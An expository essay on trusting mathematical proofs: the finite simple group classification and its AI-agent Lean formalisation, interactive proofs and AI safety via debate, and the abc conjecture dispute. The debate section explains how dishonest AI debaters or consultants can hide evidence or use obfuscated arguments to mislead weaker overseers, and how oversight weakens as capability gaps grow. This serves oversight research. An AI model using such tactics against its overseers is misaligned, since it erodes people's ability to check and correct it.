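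*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon had to fill in another omitted case after the 2004 volumes. Aschbacher has argued that a proof of this length almost certainly contains mistakes, but that any given mistake can almost certainly be repaired. Across many mistakes, though, the small chance that each one is beyond repair adds up. Suppose, using invented figures, that one page in a hundred contains a mistake and one mistake in a thousand is beyond repair. Then 15,000 pages would contain about 150 mistakes, and the chance that at least one of them is beyond repair would be about 14 per cent.

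### Hardwig's ninety-nine authors

In the same year as Gorenstein's announcement, 99 physicists published the measurement of charmed particles that Hardwig used as his example in "Epistemic Dependence". About fifty of them had spent some fifty person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups, which went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

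Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of trust. In a simplified version, Ann has evidence for one premise and Bob for another. Dora knows that the two premises together imply a conclusion, but takes both premises on trust. Ed accepts the conclusion on Dora's word. Either Dora and Ed know the conclusion through trust, or only the community of all four knows it.

In 1983 Mason was in Bob's position, Gorenstein in Dora's, and the mathematicians who used the theorem in Ed's. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* requires a grasp of a proof's overall structure and key steps, and by that standard Gorenstein came closer than almost anyone to knowing this one. But Mason had no complete proof of his premise. Nobody at the end of the chain held the evidence, so Gorenstein and the users could not know the theorem through trust. The community did not know it either, since its evidence is only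 what its members have between them. They all believed something true, and many had good reasons to believe it, but on both of Hardwig's options nobody knew it.

This doesn't refute Hardwig, who says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence and grants that a careful person can be misled. But the quasithin case shows how little his account helps Ed, who had much the same reasons for belief in 1983 as in 2004. Hardwig thinks that an expert's bias or bad faith matters less to other experts, because they can test the expert's arguments. In this case the argument was unpublished, so hardly anyone could test it. Ed could have found that out without learning any group theory, by asking where the proof of each case was published and who besides its author had checked it.

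One reply to Hardwig is that nobody has to choose between his two options. If a group has a settled way of reaching a joint view, a person can learn from the group much as she would from a single expert. The physicists had something like this. A few people drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue about how they had analysed the data. The group theorists held conferences, and referees read their articles one at a time, but no editor received the whole classification and nobody had to approve it. In 1983 the group theorists' joint view was in practice Gorenstein's. The reply therefore works better for the 99 physicists than for the hundred mathematicians.

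### Writing it down again

In the early 1980s Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began writing a second-generation proof. Aschbacher explains that they wanted partly to simplify the argument and partly to set it down carefully in one place, because some results that the original authors had treated as well known were scattered through the literature or had never appeared in print. nLab's *classification of finite simple groups* gives an expected length of 5,000 pages and reports that seven of eleven planned volumes were out by 2018. The tenth appeared in 2023, and the series was still unfinished.

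The people who can finish the project are growing old. Gorenstein died in 1992. Solomon was already an emeritus professor in 2018, when he reported on the project in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, and he, Lyons and Aschbacher are now in their late seventies or early eighties. A young mathematician gains little by spending years on a theorem that everyone already accepts. If nobody learns the proof, later readers who find a doubtful step in its 15,000 pages will have no one to ask whether it is a slip, a convention of the time or a real mistake.

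### Formalisation, 2025 and 2026

Lean contained almost none of this mathematics at the start of 2025. Harper and Wu (2025), in *Classifying the groups of order pq in Lean*, formalised the classification of groups whose number of elements is a product of two primes. For example, there are two groups with six elements and one with fifteen. The only earlier result of this sort in Lean was for groups with four elements.

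By August 2026, Nie and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, had used AI agents to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem and several later parts of the classification in about 994,000 lines. One of them, Yuan Zhou, told China Science Daily at the time that a complete formalisation was still very far off. On 26 October, Axiom, a start-up valued at $1.6 billion (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*), announced that it had completed one. Its agents had written 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

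Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, say that their code follows the first-generation proof and that Lean's kernel has checked every step. Their first plan for the agents drew on 139 papers and books, whereas the finished project lists 715. They also found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which belongs to the case that Aschbacher led. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, a step in Walter's 1986 proof is false, and the counterexample is PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. This group is on the classification's list, so specialists knew it well during the forty years the false step was in print. Axiom's team proved a new result that avoids the problem by working with Lyons and Solomon, two of the proof's original experts, and was lucky that both were still able to help.

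Axiom has a commercial interest in the claim, but others can recompile the code, as Andrew Sutherland did with the Riemann proof. Reading the final statement is harder than it was for the Riemann hypothesis, because a reader has to check the definitions of all the infinite families and of 26 sporadic groups. If a definition is too loose, it may include groups that should not be on the list, making the theorem easier to prove than the real one.

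Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, separates three tasks: constructing the groups on the list, proving that there are no others, and recognising which listed group one has found. If the classification is true, the number of elements almost always identifies a simple group, but two different simple groups have 20,160 elements. One can tell them apart by sorting each group's involutions into classes of essentially similar ones, because one group has two classes and the other has one. By September, Höhn had constructed eight of the families and fifteen sporadic groups in Lean, though not yet the Monster, working independently of the proof that the list is complete.

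### Where the parts meet

Nie and colleagues' records show where trouble arises when people or AI agents work on separate parts. Two books on the odd-order theorem define the same kind of subgroup differently. One requires every subgroup of a certain sort to have a property, and the other requires only that at least one does. Each book is consistent on its own, but an argument that moves between them needs a proof that the definitions agree. (They do, because all the subgroups in question are copies of one another.)

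In another error, an AI translation put a theorem's conclusion among its assumptions. The agents proved the theorem at once, and Lean accepted the proof. They noticed the mistake only when they tried to use the theorem in a later proof and couldn't, because they would have needed to prove its conclusion first. Checking each part separately would not have found the mistake.

When parts of the code conflicted, an agent revised the definitions and theorems involved. Nie and colleagues counted 284 such changes, 219 of them in three sections of one book. Across that book's fourteen sections, the share of items changed correlated more strongly with how often a section drew on other sections (0.86) than with its size (0.61). These changes are mostly repairs to AI-written code, and one mismatch can force several of them, so the figures do not measure how often mathematicians make mistakes. But they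 suggest that people dividing up a proof should put extra effort into the places where one part uses another.

The quasithin gap was a more basic failure, because nobody had checked that every part of the proof existed. Lean checks this automatically. If a case has no proof, the final theorem does not compile unless someone puts in an axiom or a placeholder, and Lean can list both. In a project run by people, someone has to keep a list of what is still unproved and refuse to count a case as finished just because its author says it is. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon do something like this in the second-generation proof, whose first volume lists the results they take from other authors without reproving them.

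## Interactive proofs and debate: can a weaker judge question stronger advocates?

In 1983 an outsider could have discovered the gap in the classification of finite simple groups by asking the mathematicians who worked on it what they had published. Questioning can sometimes achieve much more. In the mid-1980s computer scientists began to study conversations in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. They found that the checker can often catch a lie without being able to do the prover's work. In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI proposed a version for people judging AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which has won.

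### Telling two graphs apart

A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them, like towns joined by roads. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can rename the points of one so that its lines match the lines of the other. For example, three roads could join four towns in a chain, where no town has more than two roads, or they could all start from the same town, which then has three. That difference means no renaming can turn one network into the other. In graphs with thousands of points, the difference may be much harder to find.

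Someone who claims that two large graphs are isomorphic can prove it by giving the renaming, which is a certificate like Cole's factors. Nobody knows of a short certificate for every pair of graphs that differ. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe a conversation that does the job instead:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
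3. The prover says which of the two graphs she started from.
4. She compares his answer with the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a randomly renamed copy of one looks exactly like a randomly renamed copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and has a ½ chance of being right. A false claim therefore passes *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

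The checker need not understand how the prover tells the graphs apart, and she does not learn where they differ. Arora and Barak compare her to someone testing a friend who claims to taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. If the friend names the drinks correctly fifty times in a row, with the cups in random order, the tester has good reason to believe the claim even if both drinks taste the same to him.

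A prover who saw the coin could answer correctly every time without looking at the graphs. In other protocols, the prover sees each toss after the checker makes it, but he must never be able to predict the next one. Asking predictable questions gains the checker nothing, because the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as an ordinary certificate.

The prover can also be an untrusted computer program. Suppose a program outputs that two graphs differ in structure. The checker can pick one of the graphs by coin toss, randomly relabel its vertices, and test whether the program can identify which graph was picked. If the program is wrong and the graphs have the same structure, it passes *k* independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Passing is evidence that the program is right about that pair, but not about others.

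### What questioning can achieve in principle

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that two classes of questions are the same, a result written as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a checker can settle by questioning a prover, in a reasonable time and with a small risk of error. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) PSPACE includes the question of who wins a board game with a limit on the number of moves if both sides play perfectly. A prover who had solved such a game could therefore convince a checker of the result without showing her every line of play.

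The method turns logical claims into claims about totals, then tests the totals with random numbers. Suppose the prover has to add up the values of *x* + *y* − *xy* for every choice of *x* and *y* from 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the total is 3, but the prover says 4. The checker asks for the formula in *x* that results from adding the expression's values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The correct formula is *x* + 1, which equals 1 when *x* is 0 and 2 when *x* is 1, for a total of 3. To support a total of 4, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2*x* + 1.

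The checker picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, say 7, and puts it in place of *x*. The prover's formula gives 15. The original expression gives 7 when *y* is 0 and 1 when *y* is 1, so the total should be 8, and the checker has caught him. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so she would have missed his lie only if she had picked the crossing point, a 1 in 101 chance. With a hundred variables there are far too many values to add up, but the checker can replace the variables with random numbers one at a time and work out the expression once, at the end.

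Another theorem from the early 1990s lets a reader check a long proof by looking at a tiny part of it. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, imagines a mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem implies that a computer could rewrite the proof so that a reader need look at only 300 of its bits, chosen at random. A correct proof always passes this check, and if the hypothesis is false, any purported proof of it passes with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

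One wrong line is enough to ruin a proof, and a random sample of lines will probably miss it. The rewriting therefore spreads the effect of the wrong line over the whole text, using methods related to the codes that protect data from transmission errors. These methods rely on rules that a reader can test in a few places. For example, a table of 0s and 1s might have to satisfy the rule that the entries for *a* and *b* always add up to the entry for *a* + *b*, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If you would have to change 20 per cent of the table to make the rule hold everywhere, a random test of it fails at least 10 per cent of the time, so a few dozen tests will almost certainly find a violation.

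Both theorems assume an exact question. Arora notes that the proof has to be in a formal language before anyone can rewrite it, so a reader still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original claim. The theorems limit the checker's work but not the computing power the prover may need. Arora and Barak point out that in many known protocols the prover has to do harder calculations than the original question requires. For a proof that is already in Lean, spot checks would save little time, because nanoda checked all of Alpöge's proof in 28 minutes.

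### Is checking easier than finding?

Cole's factors were far easier to check than to find, and most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this. They conjecture that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked certificates have no fast method for finding the answer. Even if true, the conjecture covers only problems with such certificates, so it does not show that checking is easier in general.

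Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the three who proposed debate, thinks checking work is usually easier than producing it. He relies more on everyday experience than on the conjecture. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and people can tell that a machine is useful without being able to build one. If he is right, people could hand difficult research to AI systems and check the results.

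John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, denies that this holds in general, and gives computer programs as a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, since a single instruction is enough. But deciding whether someone else's program stops can be extremely hard, and Turing proved that no method works for every program. For example, a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false.

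Christiano replies that the checker does not have to accept a difficult program. If she cannot tell whether it stops, as she asked, she can tell the author to try again. Wentworth answers that checking becomes hard when there may be an adversary. Authors can keep to the kinds of program they understand, but a checker has to be ready for anything somebody might submit, including a program designed to fool her.

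Christiano's argument works when the checker sets the requirements. A journal could require Lean code with every proof, and honest authors could comply. But a checker who refuses a proof may be turning away a true theorem. The Kepler conjecture is true, yet its referees could not certify the proof they were given. Wentworth's argument is stronger when people have to judge one particular thing, such as an AI system that a company is about to release, or when they cannot say exactly what they want. A customer who orders an app with no security holes may find that defining "no security holes" precisely is as hard as writing the app. Specialists in the dispute over Yang-Mills theory similarly disagreed about what would count as a solution.

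### How a debate narrows a claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to handle questions whose answers have no certificate. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, so one system wins and the other loses. The systems learn by playing many of these games. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

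Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499. When Bob objects, she has to divide her total, and says there are 41,538 primes below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The judge checks that these add up to 78,499. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong, and Bob picks the second. Alice then divides that range in two, Bob picks a half again, and after about twenty rounds a single number is left, say 999,997. Alice is now committed to claiming that it is prime. Bob answers that it is 757 × 1,321, which the judge can check by multiplying.

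The judge has done about twenty additions and one multiplication, without counting any primes. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could have picked any half he liked and would still have ended at a number she had right. In theory, perfect debaters and a judge with limited time can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem. In a debate the rival decides where the judge should look, whereas a checker who questions a single prover protects herself with random choices.

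Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until their disagreement narrows to one small inference, which may still contain terms the judge doesn't know. Both might agree, for example, that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one such forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice denies that the free functor is unique, the judge can see that she is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Alice cannot move on to another lemma, because she said this was the *first* mistake.

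The judge in this example never checks the premises that both sides accept. If one of those premises is false, she depends on the honest side to notice and object. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge such arguments well.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits and a simple AI judge. When the judge saw six randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the images correctly. Then two AI debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar had to name its false digit at the start, and when it was allowed to switch digits during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. The debaters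 could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed, which makes this much easier to judge than an argument in words.

### Factored cognition

A debate examines only one path through an argument. Factored cognition also relies on people with little knowledge, but it gives each of them a small piece of the question so that together they cover all of it. The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups also divided their work, but each was an expert who knew the overall plan. In factored cognition, each person may have only a few minutes and see only one small question and the answers to its sub-questions.

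Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, tested the idea on people. In an experiment that William Saunders and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was sound, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants found a step implausible in some of the arguments for false claims, so the method could distinguish some bad arguments from good ones. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was sound, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

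These disagreements are a serious problem for longer arguments. Suppose people wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound steps (an invented figure). They would then accept every step of a sound three-step argument 86 per cent of the time, but every step of a sound fifty-step argument less than 8 per cent of the time. Lean's kernel can check millions of steps because it does not make such mistakes.

Someone also has to choose the pieces. Irving and colleagues argue that debate has an advantage here, because it may take superhuman skill to think of the question that exposes a lie. In a debate, the rival system has to find that question, and the judge only has to understand it.

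### Experiments with human and AI judges

The early experiments with natural-language debates gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read in full. Irving and colleagues had suggested using this difference in knowledge as a substitute for a difference in reasoning ability.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University tested whether written arguments helped judges answer hard multiple-choice questions about long stories they had too little time to read. For each question, writers produced one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, each supported by quotations. Judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than judges who saw only the quotations. Later that year, the team added a round of replies, which did not help either.

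Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used similar questions but let the judge talk with the debaters over several rounds. The debaters were people with experience of competitive debating, and they could show the judge exact quotations from the story. Other judges instead talked with a single "consultant", who argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In the debates, 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes came from errors by the honest debater, which more skilful debaters would make less often. In the consultancies, 52 per cent came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, and more skilful consultants would hide it better.

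In 2024 two teams replaced the human debaters with language models. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they answered without the story or any argument, and 88 per cent of the time with a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 48 and 76 per cent. When the team made its debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, so persuasion seems to have helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

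Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of questions, including mathematics and programming, with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. This is a reason for caution about using debate on proofs, because a judge may have every page of a proof and still be unable to follow it.

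Consultancy is also easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But a good AI model does not argue for the wrong answer half the time, so people have the third option of simply believing it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people knew that the AI system was usually right but sometimes wrong. In one, seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but not overall. In the other, people searched the web and became more confident in the system's answers, including the incorrect ones.

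The early work also usually did not record what judges believed before the debate, so a judge who was right afterwards may have known the answer all along. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judgements before and after to distinguish judges who learned from the debate from those who already knew the answer. People corrected their answers through debate, and the less confident ones gained more. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent.

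With AI judges, the results depended on the model. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. If debate had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the fall is only weak evidence that debate harmed its judgement. But if AI judges do not reliably benefit from debate, training with debate will need more human judgement, and people don't have time to judge millions of debates.

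Two other experiments changed the rules of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, so no model has to defend a false answer assigned to it. This helped weaker judges assess a stronger model's answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This was 6.3 per cent better than debate for the weakest judge but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for two stronger ones. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation also removes debate's main protection, because if both advisers make the same mistake, neither has an incentive to look for it.

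Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If Alice's false claim fits what the judge already thinks, Bob may have no argument that will change the judge's mind. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looks at a related weakness. Its instructions fix the evidence and conclusion of each speech and let only the style vary. A judge who went by the evidence alone would reach the same verdict whatever the style.

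A larger gap in ability makes every method less reliable. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied debate and three other games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points out of eleven. With a 400-point gap, the overseer succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and less than 14 per cent of the time in each of the other games. An overseer that fails almost half the time offers little protection, and the success rates fell further as the stronger system improved.

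### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false. An obfuscated argument removes this advantage. It supports a false claim, but neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the flaw in it in a reasonable time, even if both debaters know there must be one. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, described the problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

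For example, imagine a debate in 1890 about Cole's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1. Lucas had shown that it is composite, but Cole had not yet found its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 12 billion. Alice divides the numbers in that interval into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of her ten claims are true. Bob knows from Lucas's work that one is false, but he does not know which.

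Bob has to pick a range, and Alice divides it into ten again. If he guesses each time, he has about one chance in 12 billion of reaching the factor. Otherwise he ends at a number that does not divide 2⁶⁷ − 1, the judge checks the division, and Alice wins. She does not need to know where the flaw is either. Bob can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Here he could also try to explain Lucas's method to the judge, but in other cases the honest side may have no explanation that the judge can follow.

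The 2018 theory avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob would find the factor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even against a dishonest one with far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, even though the judge reads only a small part of it. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of it works.

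### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different solution, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At each stage she gains points if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other. At the end a human judge decides one small claim directly.

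In the debate about 2⁶⁷ − 1, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that he has no idea which. He therefore gives each claim a probability of 90 per cent. His certainty that one is false also implies that the number is not prime. Alice's rewards depend on the size of Bob's errors, so to gain much she has to find the false claim, the one whose range contains the factor, and she can't do that any more than Bob can. She will probably pick a true claim and gain very little, because his estimate for it is only ten percentage points too low. If she divides that range into ten as well, his next estimates will be off by only about one point.

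Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gains from false answers small and takes little more computing than hers. An honest Alice can also do well, but only if she can answer every smaller claim she makes and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates cannot greatly affect the conclusion.

Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most of them did. Her majority is lost if a sixth of all the studies are wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. An error rate of 25 per cent among the favourable studies is enough to make her conclusion fail with certainty. The risk to the conclusion is at most four times the error rate, so the argument has a stability of 4, where lower is better.

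A proof that needs all of its hundred steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two steps are ever wrong together, the chances add up to 100 per cent and the conclusion is certain to fail. A dishonest Bob could therefore attack a valid proof by giving every step a probability of 99 per cent, and Alice would gain almost nothing by showing that any one step was certain. The rules reject such arguments, even correct ones, because they provide no way to tell them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and save this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This kind of debate may therefore be more useful for scientific theories than for long proofs.

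The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can still get a particular one wrong. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it as the proof does would require the true answers, so in practice Bob would have to learn it through training. The bound on Bob's computing contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

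Training could also be slow. For an argument with a stability of 4, debated over five rounds, it might take on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal about whether Alice is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with AI models. They recommend giving the two debaters different jobs, as the experiment with a proposer and a critic did.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because the definition of stability used the probability that each claim is true given the others, instead of its probability on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof. The acknowledgements also credit Lean, a proof assistant, with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions.

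## The abc conjecture: whom to believe when experts disagree about a proof

In the experiments on debate, both advocates had to keep answering, and the researchers knew which of them was right. The dispute over the abc conjecture, a problem about adding whole numbers, has neither advantage. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a claimed proof, and in 2018 two German mathematicians said that a crucial step fails. A journal still published the proof in 2021. Very few people can follow the argument, so most mathematicians, like everyone else, have to decide whom to believe.

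### What the conjecture claims

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and their sum *c*. It compares *c* with the product of all the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, each counted once. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, ten times as large as *c*. The product is usually larger than *c*, but it can be smaller if the three numbers are made mostly of high powers of small primes. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30.

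There are infinitely many exceptions like this, such as 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and so on through the powers of 9. The conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985, is that only finitely many exceptions remain if the product is raised to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01. The most extreme known example is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343, or 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵. The product of its primes is 15,042, which has to be raised to the power of about 1.63 to reach *c*.

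The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* mentions Fermat's last theorem as one consequence. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The short deduction needs a sharper form of the conjecture, in which *c* is always less than the square of the product. If *x*, *y* and *z* were a solution with no common factor, the product of their distinct primes would be at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*³. So *zⁿ* would be less than *z*⁶, and *n* would be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for 3, 4 and 5 by 1825.

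### Papers that few could read

Mochizuki based his proof on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely alone. The four papers fill 719 journal pages and rely on many years of his earlier work. They also have their own vocabulary, including "Hodge theaters", "log-shells" and "prime-strips". Project LANA (2026), an international group trying to check IUT by computer, says all this made the papers extremely difficult to read and verify in the ordinary way.

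According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), many mathematicians trusted Mochizuki's reputation and assumed that they only had to catch up with him. From 2015 his supporters and others held workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. People sympathetic to the theory warned newcomers not to rely on their usual intuitions. Many outside experts left unable to locate the argument's main points or tell what they would have to check to be sure of the whole.

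According to Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, the deadlock was that mathematicians would not study the papers seriously until they were confident that the theory was correct, but could not become confident without studying them.

### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who later had his own theorem checked in Lean, and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent several days in Kyoto with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then released a ten-page report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. They said the proof fails near the end of the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11, and that no small change could fix it.

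Mochizuki approaches the abc conjecture through elliptic curves, which number theorists use constantly. Each curve has a size *d*, and he needs an upper limit on it. Suppose he could show that multiplying *d* by some whole number *N* greater than 1 hardly increases it, so that *Nd* ≤ *d* + *C* for a fairly small number *C*. Then *d* could be at most *C*/(*N* − 1). If *N* is 4 and *C* is 6, *d* is at most 2. Mathematicians can prove such an inequality directly for curves with a special structure, but almost all curves lack that structure.

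For the other curves, Mochizuki takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic, each inside a Hodge theater, and joins them with what he calls the theta-link. The size *d* comes from a quantity *q* attached to the curve, and *qᴺ* has size *Nd*. The link matches *qᴺ* in the first copy with *q* in the second. This preserves multiplication, because (*ab*)*ᴺ* = *aᴺbᴺ*, but not addition. For example, squaring 1 + 1 gives 4, but squaring each 1 and adding the results gives 2. The two copies therefore share only part of their structure.

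Theorem 3.11 is supposed to provide an algorithm that uses only the shared part to describe *qᴺ* in terms that make sense in the second copy, though with some blurring, which Mochizuki calls "indeterminacies". Corollary 3.12 is that the size of *q* falls within the blurred range, and this gives the inequality he needs.

Scholze and Stix looked at how the theory measures sizes, which it does using several copies of the number line. They drew six of these copies in a loop, with a rule for converting each into the next. One route round the loop multiplies sizes by the average of 1², 2², 3² and so on up to some limit, while the other leaves them unchanged. If the last square is 5², for example, the average is 11. Because the two routes give different results, nobody can compare sizes across the link without first correcting for this factor. After the correction, the inequality becomes something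 like *Nd* ≤ *Nd* + *C*, which is true for every *d* and so places no limit on it.

Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory into a different one by treating as identical objects that he deliberately keeps distinct. He agrees that doing so produces the mismatch. He says he calculates the size of *q* in two ways on the same side of the link, once directly and once through the algorithm, and never compares sizes across it. He calls the two ways "tautologically equivalent".

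Scholze and Stix wrote that they were confident the details they omitted would not affect their conclusion. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, objects that they never proved this. He adds that they have not published their report in a journal or responded to his offers of further discussion.

### Publication, and a third position

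The journal of Mochizuki's own research institute accepted the papers in 2020, almost eight years after he released them, and published them in 2021. He is its editor in chief, but his fellow editors said he took no part in the decision. Scholze told Kyodo News that his view was "unchanged". Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still considers the abc conjecture open and IUT flawed, and that hardly any expert wants to comment. nLab's *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12* states that Scholze and Stix showed the proof to be incorrect.

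Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. Mochizuki's proof requires many different versions of the same arithmetic. Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that these versions exist, so Scholze and Stix reached the wrong conclusion, but that Mochizuki's papers give no adequate way of producing them. He says that his own theory fills this gap and includes IUT as a special case. Scholze has publicly rejected Joshi's argument, and Mochizuki compares Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot.

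### Two attempts to write the step in Lean

Two groups are now trying to express the disputed step in Lean. Project LANA began preparing in the autumn of 2023 under Fumiharu Kato, now at ZEN University in Japan. The other core members are Hoshi, Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz, and Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026), Commelin and Topaz led the formalisation of Scholze's theorem on liquid vector spaces.

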